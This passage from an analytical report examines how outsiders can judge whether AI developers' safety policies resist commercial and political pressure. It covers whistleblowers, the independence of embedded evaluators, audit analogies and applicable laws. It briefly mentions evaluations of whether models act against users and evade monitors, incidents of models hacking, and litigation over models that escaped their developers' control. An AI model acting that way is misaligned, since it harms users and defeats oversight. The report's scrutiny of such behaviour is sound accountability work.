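Coxon mainly objects to Anthropic's strategy, which the company has defended openly for years. His post is therefore evidence of disagreement and of competitive pressure that Anthropic already admits. According to Nolan, executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better.

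Two of Coxon's colleagues agreed with parts of his post while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Both had something to lose by speaking, and Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. They confirmed that the pressure existed, but neither identified a safeguard that Anthropic had weakened because of it.

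If a company's senior staff can publicly agree with a critic and keep their jobs, the absence of a specific allegation is slightly stronger evidence that the problem doesn't exist than it would be at a company where no staff speak publicly.

### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who resign in public are not a random sample of a company's staff. If one employee in a hundred strongly objected to a company's safety decisions, a company of 5,000 would have 50 people who might write an alarming letter. A single resignation could therefore happen whether few or many of the other employees were concerned. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of several AI companies asked for ways to slow automated AI development. That letter is better evidence of how widespread the concern was, although it doesn't show what any company did in response.

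Other people stay quiet because speaking out could cost them money. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released former staff from the agreements. But the threat could have deterred criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out, so if few people who left before then criticised the company, that would be poor evidence that they were satisfied.

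Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In version 2.0 of its framework, it promised not to impose terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Employees may still hesitate to criticise a company when their savings are in its shares.

A witness can also have conflicting interests. Sutskever testified that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but he also runs a competing company. Testimony that damaged OpenAI could have cost him money as a shareholder and helped him as a competitor.

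Hindsight changes what witnesses believe they knew. When Sutskever was asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," though at the time he had been sure enough to recommend dismissing Altman. This is a good reason to prefer a message written the week of a decision to a recollection from two years later.

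In court, lawyers choose the documents and judges decide which ones a jury may see. Before the OpenAI trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) barred defence witnesses from testifying that OpenAI had relied on a prominent law firm's independent investigation. The court wanted to avoid a second trial about the investigation. That was sensible in a courtroom, but an outside assessor should ask for the report, which might have helped or hurt the company.

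News reports are also selective and sometimes contain mistakes. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* and Bloomberg Government covered the same recorded testimony by Murati. The first quotes her as saying that Altman was "creating chaos", while the second attributes the chaos to Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018. Reports can also get dates wrong. Nolan dates Coxon's resignation post to a Monday, MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) to Tuesday, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, to Wednesday. Two days make no difference here, but they could if someone needed to know whether a message came before or after an ultimatum.

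### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

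Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and give directors and officers a summary at least quarterly. The summaries create a dated record of what senior people knew, even if the public never sees it.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee for legitimate reasons even without the report. This is the same counterfactual test as in *Mt. Healthy*, but with a heavier burden of proof on the employer.

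The protection is much narrower than a study of motive requires:

- It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who watches a customer negotiate an exception would probably fall outside it, and so would a contractor.
- It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public.
- It doesn't cover lawful changes made for commercial reasons. An employee might find an email proving that the company loosened a voluntary rule to please an investor, but have no right under SB 53 to report it, unless the company had also broken the Act, for example by misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

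Other laws fill some of these gaps. California protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November 2026, and federal securities law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee might have grounds to report executives who told investors that a safety policy was free of commercial pressure when they knew it wasn't. Such a case would be difficult, because the employee would have to reasonably believe that the statement amounted to fraud.

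### What to ask for

An assessor who can obtain only a few documents should start with those written before the disputed change became public. The company can remove trade secrets and security details, as long as it leaves dates, authors and reasons visible.

- **Dated drafts** of the changed passage, with their edit history, including at least one from before the alleged pressure began.
- **The approval record**, showing who proposed the change, who approved it and when, and who objected. At Anthropic, this should include the Long-Term Benefit Trust's advice.
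- **The briefing papers** that the approvers received, along with any messages to them from sales, finance or government relations staff about the change.
- **Release and training schedules** from before and after the event in question, with the reason for each new date.
- **Capability assessments** in draft and final form, so that a reader can see whether a conclusion changed after someone pointed out what it would cost.
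- **A log of requests for exceptions** to usage rules and filters, with the size of each customer and the decision.
- **Standard exit agreements**, including any terms that affect a former employee's equity or freedom to criticise the company.

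## Checking whether outside evaluators are independent

Some companies now give outside evaluators access to models, records and staff that the public doesn't have. An evaluator's favourable report supports a company's claim of independence only if the evaluator is independent too.

Approval from a friendly evaluator can be much weaker evidence that safeguards are adequate than approval from a rigorous one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rigorous evaluator approves 90 per cent of adequate safeguards and 20 per cent of inadequate ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of the safeguards being adequate. If a friendly evaluator approves 95 per cent of adequate safeguards and 60 per cent of inadequate ones, the ratio is only about 1.6.

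Criticism, by contrast, is equally informative from either evaluator. The rigorous evaluator rejects 80 per cent of inadequate safeguards and 10 per cent of adequate ones, while the friendly one rejects 40 and 5 per cent, so both are eight times as likely to reject an inadequate safeguard as an adequate one. Readers therefore need to check an evaluator's independence most carefully when it has praised the company.

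### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact if only the evidence affects its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would believe it was impartial. US securities rules require both, because investors can't observe an auditor's state of mind. An auditor that owns shares in a client isn't independent in appearance, even if its audit is honest.

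METR, the nonprofit that has examined Anthropic most closely, has admitted that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) quotes this admission in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' rules, which would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

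This is a reasonable objection to METR's independence in appearance. It is weaker evidence against METR's independence in fact, because METR disclosed the ties itself and has published criticism of Anthropic. The field is small, and most people who can evaluate an advanced model know somebody who builds one, so applying accountants' rules immediately might leave very few qualified evaluators.

### Five questions about an evaluator

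An assessor can ask these questions in order:

1. **Who chooses the evaluator?** A company that chooses can avoid its harshest critics.
2. **Who pays?** An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to please.
3. **What access does it have?** An honest evaluator can still miss a problem in records it never saw.
4. **Who can edit or delay its report?** A company can remove the evidence for a finding, or hold the finding back until after a launch.
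5. **What happens after a bad report?** The company might fix the problem, ignore it or end the evaluator's access.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some further terms come from statements by OpenAI and the evaluators quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

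| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve the Transluce staff who take part |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment but uses Anthropic's models free of charge | Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. METR takes no funding from AI companies. |
| What access? | Six people with employee-like access | Apollo Research has six people there for four months, with limits on what they can see. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models. METR studies OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire analyses models' internal workings. |
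| Who can edit or delay? | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions and publication delays. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| What happens after a bad report? | METR can publish it but cannot stop a release | Transluce's unredacted findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, which can halt a release |

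### Choosing and paying

Both companies chose their own evaluators. Anthropic's framework offers a partial alternative, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need the Trust's approval. If the Trust requests a review that management did not want, that review will deserve more weight than one management arranged.

METR is funded by donations and refuses any made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It does use a significant amount of free computing from those companies, and it depends on them for access. A company that can't cut METR's budget could still refuse to let METR's staff back in, which would make METR's reports much less informative.

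Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is more exposed to the first kind. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that the consulting firm would test models and safeguards from inside the company, and that each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet.

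Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would be a small share of Accenture's revenue, which is roughly $70 billion a year, but the people doing the work could still depend on it. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did. The figures to check at Accenture are therefore Anthropic's share of the revenue of Faculty, the AI business leading the work, and the account's effect on the pay of the people who sign the reports.

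Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is a good sign, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI is not in the same position as a nonprofit. Before treating all four assessors alike, a reader should check whether Goodfire and Apollo Research have been as clear about payment as Transluce and METR.

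### Access

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. It will see at least one internal-only model, models' raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders can see how OpenAI limited its access.

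NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes other limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

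These limits have already affected one of the assessments. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo Research might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models would act against their users, or whether safeguards would catch them if they did.

Whether evaluators can check a policy's independence depends as much on what they can access as on how much. OpenAI's four assessments mostly concern how models behave and whether monitors catch bad behaviour. Even a perfect result would not show whether a competitor's launch had shortened a testing schedule. To check that, an evaluator would need the drafts, schedules and exception logs. Anthropic has said that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys models, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. METR's first big assessment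 under the new access examined the speed of AI research, but a later one could examine Anthropic's development and deployment decisions.

### Redactions and delays

For its November report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

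According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic staff and reviewing internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of what it could and could not discuss.

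Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, and also a safety reason for a company that wants to slow the AI race. Outsiders can't tell which consideration decided each redaction. Listing the reason for each one would help, even if the content stayed hidden.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. On 4 December, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf to supply the full report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the committee the same day, accepting the case against publication but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's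 first reason does not apply to this request, because a confidential copy would not accelerate anyone if the committee kept it secret. If Anthropic refuses again, it will need another reason, such as the risk of a leak.

OpenAI's terms vary by assessor. It can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce keeps editorial control but must show OpenAI its report before release, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods, which let it ask an assessor to delay publication. A short delay gives engineers time to fix a security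 hole, but an assessor should record the length of each delay and check whether a launch or share sale fell within it.

One of OpenAI's restrictions on Apollo Research could hide evidence of pressure. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. But if an employee described how a sales deadline shortened a test, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

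The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models has a similar effect. A company decides whether to release a model while it is still internal, so Transluce could not warn the public when a warning would be most useful. Its findings would still reach the safety and security committee, but outsiders would then depend on the committee, and as Fried pointed out, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business.

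### After a bad report

In May, METR (2026) published an unfavourable review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of dangerously automating AI research. After Anthropic prepared changes to its Risk Report, METR updated its review. It published both versions with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how Anthropic's changes affected the review. By August, METR staff were working inside Anthropic with deeper access than before, which is modest evidence that Anthropic did not want to punish METR for its criticism.

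METR also disagreed with part of the August Risk Report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of that Risk Report also differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, found that Anthropic had publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's remaining pause commitments depend on how much its models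 accelerate research, so the company had a reason to prefer wording that implied a smaller speedup. That does not prove the reason affected the wording, but without an evaluator who could read both versions, outsiders would not have known about the difference.

METR still has no authority to make Anthropic change anything, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any powers it has granted. Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors fits their access better than their authority, because a bank can't withdraw its supervisor's legal powers.

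### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to submit yearly pollution audits. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator for two years to test another system. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups of about equal size. One group carried on as before. For the other, the researchers changed four things:

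- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of from the factory.
- Independent technicians re-measured pollution at a random sample of factories soon after the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but re-measurement put the figure at 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 6 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

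Emissions from factories in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much emissions vary between factories), mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Truthful reports changed what factories did because the regulator could fine them or shut them down.

When an AI developer chooses and pays the firm that examines it, the conflict of interest is the same as in the experiment. But the researchers made all their changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much central payment alone would achieve. METR already works without payment, but its access depends on Anthropic's continued permission, and the experiment didn't measure that kind of dependence.

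Re-checks also worked because a second technician could measure the same chimney against a numerical limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't yet make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Some AI tests are easier to repeat. For example, a second team could rerun a test of a biological weapons filter on the same model version and compare results. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said of METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests matter too (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

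The design of the Gujarat study is therefore its most useful part for AI. A central fund could pay evaluators, someone other than the developer could assign them, and a second team could repeat a sample of their tests. Random assignment would need a larger pool of evaluators than exists today, and each would need clearance to handle secrets.

### Sponsored drug studies

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Its review of 75 papers, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely than other studies to report that a product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 per cent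 of the sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, and their methods were otherwise no worse by the usual checks. So the bias probably came from other choices, such as comparing the drug with a weak rival or deciding not to publish. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

Both problems have close equivalents in AI. A developer that sets the scope of an evaluation can steer it towards questions on which it expects to do well, so even an excellent evaluator may find nothing awkward. A company can also summarise an accurate result in a way that suits it, as with "not yet by a factor of 2".

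The drug evidence is less conclusive than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned sponsors at random. Manufacturers may simply pay for trials of the products most likely to work. They also often run the trials themselves, so the review is a better guide to AI companies' own safety reports, or to paid work whose scope the company controls, than to an unpaid assessment by METR. For these reasons, readers can't simply discount every AI evaluation by 27 per cent. It helps to read an evaluation's scope before its conclusion, and to ask which questions the evaluator wanted to include but could not.

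### Licensed evaluators or self-certified ones

The FRONTIER Act would create a system of licensed evaluators. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) supports this because the public knows about recent hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only through the companies' disclosures. Anthropic found its incidents months after they happened, when it checked its records following OpenAI's announcement. Freedman and Hadfield compare licensed evaluators to financial auditors, and expect insurers to start covering AI risks once they can rely on an outside opinion. Freedman isn't neutral, because he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach.

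Anthropic's leaked draft bill would instead have let evaluators certify themselves, which is why Bullock worried about a race to offer the easiest audit. Companies could benefit from choosing their own evaluators even if every evaluator were honest. If each evaluator had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes were independent, a developer that consulted five and published only the best result would have a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting the model passed.

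Licensing would keep out the least competent evaluators, but it wouldn't stop evaluators from favoring the companies that choose and pay them. Gujarat's auditors needed the regulator's approval to work, and many still filed false reports when the factories they audited chose and paid them. A public register would help more. If developers had to list every evaluation and its scope before it began, readers could see how many evaluators a company had tried and which reports were never published.

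Self-certification does let new groups start quickly in a field with few experts. If Cotra's doubts about the science are right, a licence today might also reward familiarity with methods that turn out to be wrong. Licensing also gives power to whoever grants the licences. An administration angry with a company, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, could threaten the company's evaluators or approve only those that suited the administration. An independent licensing body with fixed grounds for refusal and a right of appeal would reduce that danger. Self-certification avoids it, but depends on companies choosing strict evaluators when lenient ones are cheaper.

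*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's public position on evaluator independence is stricter than the one in Anthropic's draft, but its own pilot gives evaluators less access than Anthropic gives METR.

### A standards body run by the industry

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July 2026 essay by Hassabis, who proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, but it can fine or expel them from the business.

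FINRA's authority comes largely from the government. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. An AI body without similar legal backing could only ask companies to cooperate, and a company that disliked a result could leave.

Another difference is the number of members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually offend one of them without much risk. If three AI developers shared the cost of a new body equally, each would supply a third of its budget. They would also have a common interest in tests that all three could pass. A levy set by law would weaken this pressure, and so would a board with a majority from outside the industry. Freedman and Hadfield prefer evaluators outside the companies to an industry-run body.

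Elon Musk has suggested that rival developers, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. A rival has a strong motive to find faults, a motive ordinary evaluators may lack. But it also has a motive to exaggerate them or learn trade secrets, and companies that test each other repeatedly might agree to test leniently.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the tests find. That duty would give an evaluator's criticism consequences even for a company willing to put up with bad publicity.

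## How regulators and courts judge the claim

Outside evaluators see only the records that a company agrees to show them, but regulators and courts can order it to produce records and can penalise it for false statements. Depending on the law, they can examine whether the company followed its published safety framework, whether its public statements were true, or what its motive was. Most of the laws that apply to AI developers cover the first two questions. Motive usually matters only if the company has made a statement about it.

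Suppose a developer shortens its testing period to please an investor, publishes the new rule and gives "more efficient tests" as the reason. If it then tests for the shorter period, it has complied with its published policy. To show that it broke a law on truthfulness, someone would have to prove that the stated reason was false or misleading. If the developer had given no reason, there might be no false statement to challenge.

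### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes it harder for a company to stay silent about its safety policy. Under section 22757.12 of the *Business and Professions Code*, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

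The framework has to cover topics such as capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and internal governance, but the company decides what the thresholds and safeguards are. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, as saying "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company under pressure can therefore stay within the law by loosening the rule before it acts. It also has 30 days to explain a change, so it could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under it on 10 March and explain the change on 30 March.

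The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and a large developer's compliance with its framework. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) limits the term "catastrophic risk" to foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million when they amended the bill.

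The maximum fine is now $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic earned that much roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone would hardly deter a company of that size, but an official finding that it had misled the public about safety might.

The law may not cover every safety policy a company publishes. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and kept its older Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from that policy in February, but it may not have changed the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow and justify. The ban on misleading statements is broader, because it covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk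 in any document or interview.

Under the law, a developer that redacts a required document must describe and justify the redaction, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule could help a later investigation.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

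Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The state attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and report every year. Like SB 53, the Act tests whether developers comply and tell the truth. The office may be more useful than the fines because its staff can compare developers' explanations from year to year.

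The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to testing independence itself. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, requires signatories to record how and why they updated their framework, with a date and version number, and to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture, which can include giving staff who assess risks enough independence, and suitable incentives, to discourage excessive risk-taking. A regulator could check this by asking who can overrule those employees and who sets their bonuses, without proving why the company made any particular decision.

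The code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories use the code to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue. The Commission can also fine developers for misleading answers to a formal request.

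### Securities law

Investors can sue over false statements that affected what they paid for shares. The main American rule, Rule 10b-5, covers private share sales as well as stock market trades. An investor has to prove that a statement was materially false or misleading, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that relying on the statement caused a loss. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of available information.

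Companies often argue that a statement was too vague for anyone to rely on, a defence lawyers call puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out claims based on a health insurer's general statements about integrity and legal compliance. Anthropic could raise the same defence for Amodei's pledge that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", because the pledge names no safeguard, customer or date.

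The defence can fail when a company gives details. Massey Energy told investors that safety came first in its coal mines and cited its low injury rate. An explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, and shareholders alleged that the company had put production first. A judge let their case go ahead in 2012, and it settled for $265 million. If Anthropic told investors that no customer had ever obtained an exception to a particular filter, a court would probably treat that statement more like Massey's claim about its injury rate than like Cigna's general statements about integrity.

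Giving a false reason can also violate securities law, but a hidden motive alone is not enough. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), directors had recommended a merger to minority shareholders at what they called a "high" and "fair" price. The shareholders alleged that the directors did not believe this and wanted to keep their seats. The Supreme Court held that directors' stated reasons can be misleading statements of fact, but that shareholders must also show that the statement misled them about its subject, such as the value of their shares. An investor in an AI company would likewise need to show that a false reason hid something about the business, for example that its managers give in whenever a large customer complains.

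These cases can be hard to win even when the government doesn't have to prove intent. New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil under a state law with no intent requirement, alleging that the company told investors it was using one set of assumptions about future climate costs while it planned with another. The state lost at trial in 2019 because the judge found it hadn't shown that a reasonable investor would have been misled. An AI company whose public framework differed from its private practice could likewise argue that the difference wouldn't have misled a reasonable investor.

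### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. For a first offence it can usually obtain only an order to stop, with penalties if the company breaks the order. State laws are similar, but many allow penalties for a first offence.

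Consumer cases are easiest when customers can measure what was promised. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge let part of a proposed class action over Anthropic's advertising go forward, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading". The dispute is about how much use subscribers to the most expensive versions of Claude were offered, and nobody can measure a company's resistance to pressure in the same way.

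A company may also argue that it was taking part in a public debate, not advertising. Nike made this argument after Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued over its press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that these could count as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual statements about its own business to potential customers. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false. AI companies also publish essays and give interviews about their own conduct, and some of the people who read them are customers.

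### Testing the "unrelated" statement

Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that version 3.0 of its safety framework was unrelated to its negotiations with the Pentagon. The table shows how each law applies to that denial.

| Law | Who could bring a case | What they would have to prove | What they could compel | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The denial was materially misleading about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk | Drafts, emails and board papers | The good-faith exception |
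| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Anthropic made a false statement that the Act covers | The same kinds of records | The Act was not in force in February |
| EU AI Act and code | The European Commission | Anthropic broke a duty in the Act, or misled the AI Office in answer to a formal request | Documents and information | Anthropic made the denial to an American newspaper, not to the AI Office |
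| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or people who bought or sold the shares | The denial was false, material to investors, and knowing or reckless; investors must also prove reliance and loss | The SEC can demand documents and testimony at once; investors usually have to survive a motion to dismiss first | Anthropic was still private, so few people were trading its shares |
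| Federal consumer law | The FTC | The denial was likely to mislead reasonable customers on something that affected their choices | Documents and testimony | Few customers would have chosen Claude because of the denial |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general, or customers who lost money | Much the same, depending on the state | Subpoenas for officials; court-ordered disclosure for customers | Whether a denial to the press counts as commercial speech |

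All of these cases would depend on what "unrelated" meant. If the dispute affected only the release date, the policy's content would still be independent of it, but it would be false to call the two "unrelated".

A plaintiff normally has to show that a statement was more likely false than true. On the invented inputs used earlier, the probability that version 3.0 was a response to the Pentagon was about 3 per cent given Holden Karnofsky's account of the drafting, and the probability that the dispute affected its date was 28 per cent. Both are too low to win a case. But a regulator can demand documents even when the probability is below 50 per cent, so an investigation could change those figures substantially.

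A falsehood about the date is more plausible than one about the Pentagon's role, but less serious in law. If an email proved that Anthropic chose the date to avoid attention, the company would be embarrassed, but the date probably would not matter to an investor's valuation or to the management of catastrophic risk. An email proving that the Pentagon caused Anthropic to drop the pause commitment would matter under several of these laws, but there is no public evidence that such an email exists.

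Private investors are in the most awkward position. Federal law requires their securities complaints to state facts that strongly suggest intent, but normally prevents them from obtaining the company's documents until a judge has accepted the complaint. Those documents often contain the evidence of intent, so many such cases depend on information from a former employee or an earlier government investigation.

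### Enforcement and litigation so far

Nobody appears to have brought any of these cases over the February denial. Most legal action in 2026 has concerned models that escaped their developers' control, although some of it would give officials the records they need to examine motive.

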